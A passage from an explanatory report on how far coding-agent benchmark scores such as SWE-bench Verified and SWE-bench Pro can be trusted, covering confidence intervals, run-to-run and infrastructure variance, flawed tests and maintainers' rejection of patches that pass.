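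### "Production" and "true problem-solving capabilities"

Other wording in a paper can conflict with its scope statement. The full title of the MLOps-Bench paper describes testing agents on "Production ML Engineering in Real Repositories", and the word "production" appears again in the abstract. Tran and colleagues use the word for a type of work, and their tasks do resemble work on systems in use, but their agents edited frozen copies of open-source code. The more accurate phrase "production-style" appears in the limitations section, and the warning about deployment comes even later.

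The best score is 31.2%, so few readers of the abstract will conclude that agents are ready to run production systems alone. The same wording would be more misleading if the best score were 90%, and scores on coding benchmarks have tended to rise quickly.

Scale makes a stronger claim for SWE-bench Pro. As of March 2026, Scale Labs' page described the benchmark as "a more accurate measure of an agent's true problem-solving capabilities" than its predecessor, in settings that mirror professional software development. Just before that sentence, the page reported that top models resolved about 23% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, compared with more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

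The lower scores show that SWE-bench Pro was harder for those models, but not that it measured their ability more accurately. A benchmark also becomes harder if its tests reject correct patches or its instructions leave out something the tests require. Gerek and colleagues note that audits of both benchmarks have found problems with the task descriptions and the scope of the tests.

Scale has better arguments for the comparison. It took the public tasks from repositories whose licences may discourage companies from training on them, and it obtained 276 more from startups' private code. Both choices reduce the chance that a model has memorised the answers. They support the narrower claim that SWE-bench Pro scores probably depend less on memory than SWE-bench Verified scores did. "True problem-solving capabilities" is a much broader claim because it refers to a construct. According to the view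 Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden defend, Scale would have to show that differences in this ability cause the differences in scores.

### Whether a disclaimer restrains anyone

None of these papers tested whether a scope statement changes how readers use a score, and there are reasons to doubt that it changes much. The warnings for MLOps-Bench, Trace2Eval and ImpasseBench are in ethics sections near the end of the papers. BulkPR-Bench's is in a passage on release, licensing and ethics, after a description of which licence covers which files. A manager who sees a percentage on a leaderboard or in a sales presentation is unlikely to read those sections.

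The statements aren't legally binding either. Xiong and colleagues plan to release their code under the MIT License and their tasks under CC BY 4.0. Both licences allow commercial use without requiring users to follow the authors' advice on interpretation. A company could cite its BulkPR-Bench score to justify unattended merging without breaching either licence.

When people argue over a decision, a buyer can still quote a scope statement to a vendor, and a company that ignores the statement can hardly claim that the benchmark's authors endorsed its choice. But adding a disclaimer takes authors almost no effort, and it can protect them from blame while the headline score keeps attracting attention.

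Stating limits alongside the score probably works better. Xiong and colleagues do this in their abstract, which reports the top scores on the ranking metric and, soon afterwards, that only 8 of 324 runs completed a queue exactly. The abstract does not include the scope statement, but anyone who reads both figures has a reason to doubt that the agents can merge on their own, even without reading the ethics passage.

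Leaderboards usually have less room for explanation. Ganhotra, who writes about coding benchmarks, proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail, a record that lets outsiders retrace how a result came about. For Agent A, a useful trail would contain its 500 patches, the test logs, and the exact model, harness, settings and budget. Readers could then examine the failures instead of relying on the 80% score, and check whether the patches that passed did what the issues asked.

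Public records have already made such checks possible. Gerek and colleagues could grade thousands of old patches because teams had published them with their SWE-bench results. They should have had 7,500 patches with verdicts, one for each of 15 systems on each of 500 tasks, but 201 were missing because a system had produced no patch or its team had published no evaluation log. Xiong and colleagues promise instructions for recalculating their tables from saved run records.

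An audit trail mainly helps people check the scoring and, to some extent, whether a result would repeat. It cannot show that an agent will succeed on other code or that a company should stop reviewing the agent's changes. One drawback of publishing everything is that future models may train on the solutions. Scale could not release the patches for its private tasks without exposing parts of the startups' code, but it could publish the verdict on each task and the settings of each run.

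## From one score to a repeatable difference between systems

The most modest claims about Agent A are that it would score about 80% again and that it is better or worse than another system at the same kind of task. Suppose Agent B resolves 410 of the same 500 tasks, or 82%. Whether this shows that B is better depends on how much both scores would change if the company repeated the test. The company could repeat it with 500 new tasks, with the same tasks, or on different machines, and the scores could change for a different reason each time.

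### The error bar on 80%

Imagine that the 500 tasks are a random sample from a large collection of similar ones, and that the result on one task gives no hint about the result on another. The standard error measures how far a score from such a sample typically lies from the average over the whole collection:

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *N*) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018

The standard error is 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, here 3.5 points, so Agent A's interval is 76.5% to 83.5%. If evaluators repeatedly drew new samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average.

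Small benchmarks have much wider intervals. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 39 tasks that involved reproducing the results of scientific papers from their code and data. For an agent that got 38 right (97.4%), the interval ran from 86.8% to 99.5%. The formula above doesn't work for an agent that got all 39 right, because it gives a standard error of zero. A method that works better near 100% gave that agent an interval of 91% to 100%.

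### Comparing two agents task by task

If Agents A and B had worked on separate sets of tasks, the 2-point gap between them would have a standard error of about 2.5 points. But they attempted the same tasks, so an evaluator can pair the results:

| | B resolved it | B did not |
|---|---|---|
| A resolved it | 380 | 20 |
| A did not | 30 | 70 |

On 450 tasks the agents had the same outcome, which favours neither. Only the other 50 tasks help to separate them:

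standard error of the gap = √(30 + 20 − (30 − 20)² / 500) / 500 ≈ 0.014

Pairing reduces the standard error to 1.4 points, and the 95% interval for B's lead runs from −0.8 to +4.8 points. McNemar's test gives a similar result. If the agents were equally good, each of the 50 tasks would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 would occur about one time in five. The company therefore cannot conclude that B is better, nor can it conclude that the agents are equal, since B might be almost 5 points ahead. If the same pattern continued, the company would need nearly twice as many tasks to rule out a tie.

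Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommended paired comparisons for language models in general. These comparisons need no extra runs, but they do need each system's result on every task, so two leaderboard percentages are not enough.

### Tasks from the same repository

Both calculations assume that tasks are independent. Tasks from one repository share a codebase, a style of testing and often the same few people writing the issues, so an agent that misunderstands the project's structure may fail several of them for the same reason. Statisticians describe this with the intra-repository correlation, ρ, the share of the variation in results that lies between repositories rather than within them. With *m* tasks in each repository, the variance of the score grows by a factor called the design effect:

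design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

If the 500 tasks come from 12 repositories with about 42 tasks each, and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 41 × 0.05, or about 3. The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of that, to 3.1 points, and the interval widens from ±3.5 points to about ±6. The 500 tasks then provide about as much information as 160 independent ones.

A ρ of 0.05 is somewhat high for SWE-bench Verified. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) found a median ρ of 0.034 across past submissions, which would give about plus or minus 5.4 points. However, only three of the benchmark's repositories have 40 or more tasks and two have fewer than five, and such unequal sizes raise the design effect above what the formula gives. The median ρ fell to 0.012 after the researchers removed the effect of task difficulty, so repositories seem to matter largely because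 some have harder tasks.

An error bar that ignores all this can be far too small. The simple estimate of 1.8 points is 43% below the 3.1 points obtained when clustering is taken into account. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors reported in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

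Clustering often affects the comparison between A and B less, because a repository that is hard for both agents lowers both scores. It still matters when one agent does unusually well in particular repositories. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) checked five versions of SWE-bench by resampling their results. Holding each repository's share of the tasks fixed changed the size of the leading group by at most one model. Letting the results for all tasks in a repository vary together changed the leading group in some versions. A ranking may therefore hold for new tasks from the same repositories but not for tasks from new repositories.

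### Hand-picked repositories

An evaluator can also base the interval on variation between repositories rather than between tasks. Xiong and colleagues did this for BulkPR-Bench, where a model's score is the mean of its averages on 18 repositories. They drew 18 of these averages at random, with repeats allowed, and calculated their mean. They repeated this 10,000 times and used the spread of the means to set the interval. Claude Opus 4.8's score of 66.6% has an interval from 60.4% to 73.2%.

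This interval shows how much the score depends on which of the 18 repositories carry more weight. It would describe repositories in general only if the 18 were a random sample of them. Xiong and colleagues instead chose repositories for active development, builds and tests that other people could reproduce, and evidence of a suitable licence, so an abandoned project with broken tests could not be selected.

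A larger suite chosen in the same way would not solve this. Suppose half of all repositories are well kept and half are neglected, and Agent A resolves 80% of tasks in the well-kept ones and 50% in the rest. Its average is 65%. On a benchmark that includes only well-kept repositories, Agent A will score about 80%, and adding more well-kept repositories will narrow the confidence interval around that score without moving it toward 65%.

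### Running the same agent again

If the company runs Agent A again on the same 500 tasks, the choice of tasks can't explain any difference between the two scores. The agent may still act differently because models usually generate text partly at random, and opening a different file early on can lead to a different patch.

How much a score varies between runs depends on how many tasks the agent resolves only some of the time. Suppose Agent A always resolves 350 tasks, never resolves 50, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 100. Its average is 80%, and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25) / 500, or 1 point. About 95% of runs would land between 78% and 82%, so we can be fairly confident that it would score about 80% again on these tasks. But two runs of Agent A would quite often differ by at least 2 points, which is the size of Agent B's lead.

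Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They combined three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words), and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Results still varied at temperature zero, which in theory removes the randomness. This was partly because the software that runs the models performs its arithmetic slightly differently from one run to the next. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

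An average can also hide how often a model fails tasks that it sometimes solves. In the simpler harness, the model Devstral-2 resolved 63.5% of the tasks on average. It would resolve 76.2% at least once in five attempts, but only 49.1% in all five.

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend several runs per task. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarises their power analysis, which suggests about nine runs to detect a 2-point gain and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain. These figures may not fit current systems, since the best average in the study was about 64%. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), Jarmak warns against treating the measured spread as universal and advises teams to measure their own.

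In *AgentLens* (2026), one mid-range model attempted the same 32 test scenarios five times. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall quality index still varied little between runs (standard deviation 0.94 on a 100-point scale) because gains on some scenarios offset losses on others.

Extra runs do not make up for having few tasks. In the example of Agent A, averaging an unlimited number of runs would reduce the standard error for new tasks only from 1.8 to 1.5 points. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of web applications, repeated its evaluation of the closed-source models three times. It states that the resulting standard deviations do not include uncertainty from the choice of the 32 applications, and that gaps of about 0.01 on its 0-to-1 scale do not establish a ranking. Some leaderboards now require repeated runs. Terminal-Bench 2.1,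 for example, asked for at least five public trials per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026).

### Different machines

Repeated runs on one machine cannot reveal an advantage that the machine gives in every run. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), engineers ran the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six allowances of memory and processing power. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one.

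Under the strictest limit, the system shut down any container that even briefly exceeded its allowance, and 5.8% of attempts ended in infrastructure errors. Tripling the allowance cut these errors to 2.1% but barely changed the score, since most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Raising the allowance further added almost 4 more points to the score, because the agent could now use approaches that needed more memory. For example, on one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of Python libraries. That works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container ran out before the model had written any of its solution.

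SWE-bench tasks need less memory, and giving them five times as much raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations. Agent B's 2-point lead is below that threshold. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0, and report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

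The grading program also runs on a machine, so its results can change even when the patches do not. Ding, Tong and colleagues tested this in October 2026 (*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*) using the public archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which a coding agent modifies itself and uses test results to choose between its versions. They took 1,929 SWE-bench Verified results from the archive and ran the tests on each stored patch six times, three with ample processing power and three with very little.

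Only two of the 1,929 gave mixed verdicts across the runs with ample power. Another 23 (1.2%) disagreed with the archive in all six runs:

- Seven followed a change to the list of required tests.
- Nine involved tests that needed a web address, which the isolated containers could not reach.
- Seven came from one Django task and had no clear cause. They did not recur on a second machine.

When Ding and colleagues used rebuilt versions of the containers, 16 verdicts (0.83%) changed.

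None of this changed the archive's main conclusions. The best version of the agent had resolved 100 of 200 tasks against 87 for the runner-up, and the three variants of the system kept their order. At least 13 verdicts would have had to change, all in the runner-up's favor, to overturn the choice of the best version. Ding and colleagues say that their test therefore shows nothing about close decisions. Agent B leads Agent A by ten tasks out of 500, and a change rate of 0.83% would affect about four of each agent's verdicts. That could shrink the lead but would be unlikely to reverse it on its own.

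A second experiment switched off the grader's internet access and reran patches that had already passed SWE-bench Pro. The change could affect 59 of these patches, and none of those 59 failed. With so few patches, the true failure rate could still be almost 5%. On tasks chosen because trouble seemed likely, a grader that stored only the libraries needed for the human repair rejected 6 of 15 previously accepted patches. All 6 passed once the libraries they needed were available.

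### When the score depends on speed

Some benchmarks ask agents to make a program faster, which is harder to grade consistently than passing a test. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues audited three of these benchmarks in July 2026. They ran the official human-written improvement for each of 740 tasks three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, and checked whether it still met the benchmark's rule for a valid task.

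| Benchmark | Tasks valid in all 12 replays | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|
| GSO | 39 of 102 | −54.20% |
| SWE-Perf | 11 of 140 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 411 of 498 | −56.04% |

SWE-Perf did worst even though its timings were the steadiest of the three. Its median improvement was so close to zero that ordinary variation of about 1.4 points could hide it or make it look like a slowdown.

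The scoring rule also affected the ranking. GSO counts a patch as a success if it is correct and at least as fast as the human version. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speed-up by the human's for each task and combines the ratios with a harmonic mean, which gives very low values great influence:

score = *N* / (sum of 1/ratio over all tasks), with no ratio counted as less than 0.001

An agent that matched the human on all 498 tasks would score 1. If it matched the human on 497 and got the minimum on the other, its score would be 498 / (497 + 1,000), or about 0.33. Among the real submissions, the worst ten tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight.

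Eight systems appeared on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards, which ordered 9 of the 28 pairs differently. GPT-5 came seventh on one and second on the other. When Chen and colleagues rescored the SWE-fficiency results with GSO's rule, the number of pairs ordered differently fell to six, so the scoring rule explains part of the difference, and the tasks presumably explain much of the rest. Raising the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5 changed the rank of six of the eight systems. A buyer who fears the worst cases could reasonably choose a rule that penalizes them severely, but repeating the test cannot show which rule is right.

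### The top of the SWE-bench leaderboard

Close scores are common at the top of a leaderboard because the best systems solve most of the same tasks. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the published verdicts for 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified in September 2026. The two leaders had each resolved 396 of the 500 tasks. The top ten had all resolved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, so only the remaining 164 could distinguish them.

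Liu and colleagues then applied McNemar's test to each pair of neighbouring systems in the top thirty and found no significant difference in any of the 29 pairs. Neighbours typically differed by one in the number of tasks solved, but had different outcomes on about 61 tasks. Systems up to five places apart were no easier to tell apart.

The result for neighbours is not very surprising, because thirty systems within 8.8 points are on average 0.3 points apart, far too little for any test with 500 tasks to detect. The results for all 435 pairs in the top thirty are more informative. The test separated 194 of them, or 41 after correcting for the number of comparisons. Liu and colleagues suggest publishing tiers instead of ranks, and their method gives two or three tiers depending on the correction. They also point out that failing to separate two systems does not prove them equal, so "converged"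 in the title is stronger than the evidence supports.

Removing the tasks that everyone solves does not make it easier to tell closely ranked agents apart. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty agents on the 209 tasks that still divided the top twenty, the spread in scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points. The paired test still could not distinguish any agent from the next one in the ranking, because the removed tasks had not affected its result. Distinguishing a typical pair near the top would take about 26,000 more tasks of the same kind. For one example pair, about 900 would be enough if one agent solved a larger share of the tasks on which the two differed.

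The study covered submissions from 2023 to 2025 and had only one run of each, so it could not account for variation between runs. Doing so would make the order at the top even less certain. The leader was also probably lucky. If ten equally good systems each ran once, with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, the highest score would on average be about 1.5 points above their true rate. *SOTA or Luck?* calls this the winner's curse.

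### Large gaps and long trends

These problems mostly affect small differences. Liu and colleagues also applied the same test to the full SWE-bench set of 2,294 tasks, where 24 submissions scored between 0.2% and 52.6%. It separated 14 of the 23 pairs of submissions next to each other in the ranking, whose typical gap was 42 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, they measured how consistently the tasks rank the systems, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The result was 0.994 for all 134 submissions but 0.475 for the top ten. The benchmark can therefore separate strong systems from weak ones but cannot rank the strongest.

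Large gaps also hold up when the unit of analysis is the repository rather than the task. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) found a 17.2-point difference on SWE-bench Verified between two set-ups of the Qwen3.6 model. Resampling the 11 repositories gave an interval of 9.6 to 20.1 points. The better set-up led in six repositories and tied in five. In a cruder test that counts only which set-up led in each repository, six leads to none would give a *p*-value of 0.031, but a correction for running six tests raised it to 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. On SWE-bench Pro, the better set-up led in all 11 repositories.

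The best SWE-bench Verified score rose by about 48 points between August 2024 and February 2026. That is many times the error bar on a 500-task score, so chance cannot explain it, and a trend across many systems depends little on any one lucky run. But averaging over many systems does not remove a bias that shifts most of the later scores in the same direction, such as newer models having seen more of the solutions in training.

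## From passing tests to an acceptable change

Even if the company has repeated its test and is confident that Agent A resolves about 80% of these tasks, it still doesn't know whether maintainers would merge 80% of the agent's patches. A patch can pass the benchmark's tests and still fail to do what the request asked, be incorrect in cases the tests don't cover, or be unacceptable to a maintainer.

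### Four properties of one patch

Take a project with a function that averages a list of numbers:

```python
def average(values):
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

A user reports that it crashes when the list contains `None`, Python's marker for a missing value. The user wants the function to skip missing values, and to return `None` if no numbers are left. The fail-to-pass test checks that `average([2, None, 4])` gives 3, and the pass-to-pass test checks that `average([1, 2, 3])` still gives 2. An agent submits this version:

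```python
def average(values):
    values = [v for v in values if v]
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

Both tests pass, so the task counts as resolved. But the patch does only part of what the user asked, because a list of only missing values still crashes the function. It also introduces a bug that neither the request nor the tests cover. Python treats zero as false, so `if v` removes zeros along with the missing values, and `average([0, 4])` now returns 4 instead of 2.

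A maintainer who noticed either fault would reject the patch, and might still reject it after the agent fixed both. If the project already has a `drop_missing` function that its other statistics use, the maintainer may want the agent to call that instead of writing a second filter. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) lists duplicated logic, unnecessary complexity and fragile assumptions among the problems that a passing patch can introduce.

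A maintainer's approval is evidence that a patch is acceptable, but it doesn't prove that the patch works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged fixes that coding agents had written to improve a program's performance. Nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the unfixed code, so they could not have shown that the fix worked.

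### Tests that accept wrong patches and reject right ones

Benchmark builders check that the tests fail on the old code and pass with the human-written fix. This shows only that the tests can tell those two versions apart. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWEPatchTest*, a benchmark for tests written by models, that a set of tests can meet this condition and still accept an incorrect patch or reject a correct one. The same is true of tests written by people.

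Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, gave early evidence that incorrect patches can pass a benchmark's tests. They had a language model write additional tests for SWE-bench tasks and ran them on patches that had already passed. When a patch behaved differently from the human-written fix, two of the researchers examined it by hand. They found 36 tasks with insufficient tests. Twenty-six of these tasks belong to SWE-bench Verified, and 92 of the 584 patches that had passed on them were wrong.

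One of the 36 tasks came from seaborn, a Python library for charts. A function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values had to handle missing values, but the original test covered only data with values missing from both x and y. One agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if their lengths differed. The patch passed the test but failed whenever only x had a missing value.

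SWE-bench Pro has similar gaps. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, audited 100 randomly chosen tasks with help from Claude. One task was to let people register on a forum with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address. In another task, the original developers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The tests required this mistaken behavior, so a correct patch would fail.

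A one-character mismatch between a task description and its hidden tests can cause correct solutions to fail and incorrect ones to pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) describes a task in which the agent had to convert entries in a book's table of contents to text. The description showed one space at the start of each line, but the hidden tests required two. An agent that followed the description therefore failed, while one that wrote two spaces passed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* identifies the project as OpenLibrary.

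Test errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the resolve rate. Suppose 400 of Agent A's 500 patches correctly address their issues, but 40 of these fail the tests and 40 of the other 100 pass. The resolve rate is still 80%, although 80 of the 500 test results are wrong.

### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI has audited both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. It closely examined only some of the tasks in each, so interpreting its percentages requires knowing how it selected those tasks.

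| | SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | SWE-bench Pro, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 (public part) |
| Rule for selecting tasks | OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs | An automated filter flagged them as possibly broken |
| Tasks selected | 138 | 286 |
| Tasks judged flawed | 59.4% of the 138, or 82 | 200 in an agent-assisted review, 249 in a human review |
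| Share of the whole benchmark | At least 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

At least six experienced engineers reviewed each selected SWE-bench Verified task, and another team checked any problems they reported. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details of the original fix. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One SymPy pull request fixed three issues, but the task built from it described only one and tested all three. A further 5.1% had other faults.

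The 59.4% is the flawed share of the 138 audited tasks, or 82 tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* gave it as the share of the whole benchmark, which would be 297 tasks. The 362 tasks outside the audit may contain more faults, but probably at a lower rate, because the audit selected tasks that models kept failing, and unfair tests are one reason for such failures. Few tasks with overly lenient tests would have been among the 138, because models tend to pass them. The audit is therefore strong evidence that some tests reject correct patches, but little evidence of how many accept wrong ones.

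For SWE-bench Pro, the filter flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In the agent-assisted review, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final judgement. In the human review, five engineers examined each task. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks in the benchmark at about 30%, between the two results, and withdrew its recommendation to use it. The reviews differed most over lenient tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

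Models can still pass tasks counted as broken. By the time of the audit, the top score on the public tasks had risen to 80.3%. If nobody could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be 72.6% by the agent-assisted count and 65.9% by the engineers' count. The leading model must therefore have passed at least 56 tasks that reviewers considered broken. Lenient tests, lucky guesses or knowledge of the published solutions could explain some of these passes.

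Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, also audited SWE-bench Pro. It found wrong verdicts in about a third of the attempts it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve has an interest in that result, but DeepSWE does address one of the faults OpenAI found. Epoch AI notes that its tests do not require one particular implementation.

### What four maintainers would have merged

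Better tests would still not show whether a maintainer wants the change. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which it asked four maintainers this question. Two were from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; one was from Sphinx, a documentation tool; and one was from pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

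The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of their projects restored to the original state. They did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch, though they may sometimes have guessed. They said whether they would accept each patch or request changes, and why. To make some allowances for the agents, METR removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers not to reject a patch for lacking tests.

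Maintainers also reject patches written by people, so METR included 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its corrected rate is 0.34 / 0.68, or 50%.

After this correction, the rate at which maintainers would merge patches averaged 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score (standard error 2.7 points). Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, these gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23% of all the patches, or 33% after the correction. METR summarizes this as maintainers not merging roughly half of the patches that pass.

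The corrected gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the study cannot distinguish the project's standards from the individual reviewer's.

Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions. Others were more serious because the patch broke other code or did not fix the reported problem, even though it had passed the tests. The review included 61 passing patches from GPT-5 and 60 from Claude 4 Opus, but METR judged GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

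METR also estimated the task length, in human working time, at which a model fails half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it was about 50 minutes based on test results and about 8 minutes based on maintainers' decisions. SWE-bench has few long tasks, so these estimates are rough.

METR lists three things it does not claim:

- It does not claim that agents are incapable of passing maintainers' review. Better prompting might fix many of the problems.
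- It does not compare agents with people under equal conditions, since the agents had one attempt and people usually revise their work after feedback.
- It does not claim that benchmarks carry no information or are useless for comparing models.

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. If maintainers would have merged some of those patches, the true gap is smaller than METR's estimate. In a side check of 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, METR found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. But it had not chosen these patches at random, and OpenAI's audit of harder tasks found many tests that reject correct work.

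### Requirements that come from code review

Maintainers' verdicts are expensive and hard to repeat. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns some of the requirements that reviewers raise into tests. In one review, a contributor to Pydantic, a data-validation library, had added the requested feature in a way that changed a public interface. The reviewer asked for a version that would not break programs relying on the old interface. One test can check the new feature, and another can check that the old interface still works.

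The researchers used a language model to extract requirements like this from past review comments. An agent then looked for other projects where the same requirement made sense and planted a bug there. Each of the 303 tasks, from 75 Python repositories, has a functional test for the bug and a constraint test for the reviewer's requirement. It also has two reference repairs, one that passes both tests and one that passes only the functional test. These repairs show that an agent can satisfy both demands and that fixing the bug does not automatically satisfy the reviewer's requirement. The researchers inspected all the final tasks by hand.

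The four models in the main experiment received the requirement in writing along with the bug report:

| Model | Passed the functional test | Also met the requirement | Share of passing repairs that broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 160 | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 130 | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 120 | 35.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 13 | 53.6% |
| Total | 644 | 423 | 34.3% |

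Of the 644 repairs that fixed the bug, 221 (34%) broke a requirement that the agent had been able to read. When the researchers left the requirement out of the instructions, about 49% of the passing repairs broke it. However, all four models passed fewer functional tests when the instructions included the requirement, by 0.7 to 9.9 percentage points. Each model made only one attempt per task in each condition, so some of that drop may be chance.

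Requirements that a fix cover more than the reported case were among the hardest. GPT-5.5 met 63% of these after fixing the bug, compared with 82% of the requirements to distinguish missing values from empty ones.

The 34.3% is not an estimate of how often reviewers would reject agents' work. He and colleagues kept only tasks in which a natural repair could break the requirement, which makes violations more likely than in ordinary work. The maintainers of the 75 repositories had also not asked for these requirements, which came from review comments elsewhere. On the other hand, the researchers discarded comments that were about naming, formatting or documentation, or were too vague to test, although a human reviewer can reject a patch for any of those reasons.

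### Feedback, disagreement and newer models

METR's gap and Agent A's 80% both describe first submissions, so the comparison is fair in that respect. A company whose developers send patches back for revision should end up with more usable ones, but METR did not measure how many more, or how much reviewer time this would take. The SWE-Gate results suggest that giving an agent written requirements helps but does not solve the problem, because GPT-5.5 still broke nearly three in ten of them.

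Reviewers may also be less receptive to agents' code outside a blinded study. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked code reviewers how willing they would be to accept a revision without further explanation once it had passed the automated checks. When the revision restructured code without changing its behaviour, 146 respondents were less willing to accept an AI-generated version than a human one, and 21 were more willing. For added tests, 81 were less willing and 39 were more willing. These are stated attitudes, not actual decisions, but they suggest that acceptability depends partly on who wrote the code and how well they can explain it.

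Disagreement among maintainers is a more serious problem for METR's numbers. Maintainers rejected almost a third of the patches that their own projects had once merged, so an agent's rejected patch might have been accepted on another day. METR corrects for this on average by dividing agents' acceptance rates by 68%, the share of previously merged patches that maintainers accepted, but that figure comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Dividing by 55% instead would reduce the 24-point gap to about 16 points, and dividing by 81% would raise it to about 30.

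The correction also assumes that reviewers sometimes reject a good patch but never accept a bad one. Suppose they also accept one bad patch in ten. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would then have written about 41% good patches, not 50%:

(0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10) ≈ 0.41

In that case, METR's correction is too favourable to the agents. If the maintainers recognised some of the human patches, however, they may have accepted more of them than they otherwise would, which would make the agents look worse by comparison. A gap remains under any of these adjustments, but its size is uncertain.

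The models are old as well. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the most recent in METR's study, dates from 2025, and METR acknowledges that newer ones might do better. The change from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved code quality. But over all five models, the benchmark score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate. METR considers this weak evidence, and the difference shrank to a statistically insignificant 4.1 points a year when it left out GPT-5, which had not been the best model at its release.

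The 24-point gap should therefore not be applied to a system from autumn 2026, but GPT-5.5's results on SWE-Gate show that a later model still had the problem. A resolve rate cannot show whether the problem has since become smaller, because the same tests would pass either way.

### Grading with rubrics

Some newer benchmarks try to include the maintainer's judgement in the score by using rubrics. A rubric is a list of written criteria, often weighted, that a person or a language model checks the patch against. FrontierCode's rubrics include the maintainers' lists of unacceptable faults.

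One FrontierCode task asked the agent to send every warning in a program through a new function called `LOG_WARNING`. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the function and wrote the others directly to the error output. The user would see the same text. But if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its messages, the first line would go to one place and the rest to another. Under the rubric, this is a reason to reject the patch, but a test that compared the program's output would miss it.

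FrontierCode also tries to reduce wrong rejections. A language model can adapt the reference tests to the function names an agent chose, so a different name does not count as a failure. The task authors tried to write a wrong solution that would pass and a correct but unusual one that would fail, and used the results to fix the rubric. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

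The evidence that these grades are more accurate comes mainly from the benchmark's own builder, Cognition. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, but describe it in one place as fewer wrong acceptances and in another as fewer wrong acceptances and rejections. The tasks are private, which helps keep them out of training data but prevents outsiders from checking the grades. Epoch AI, which tracks benchmarks, labels FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info".

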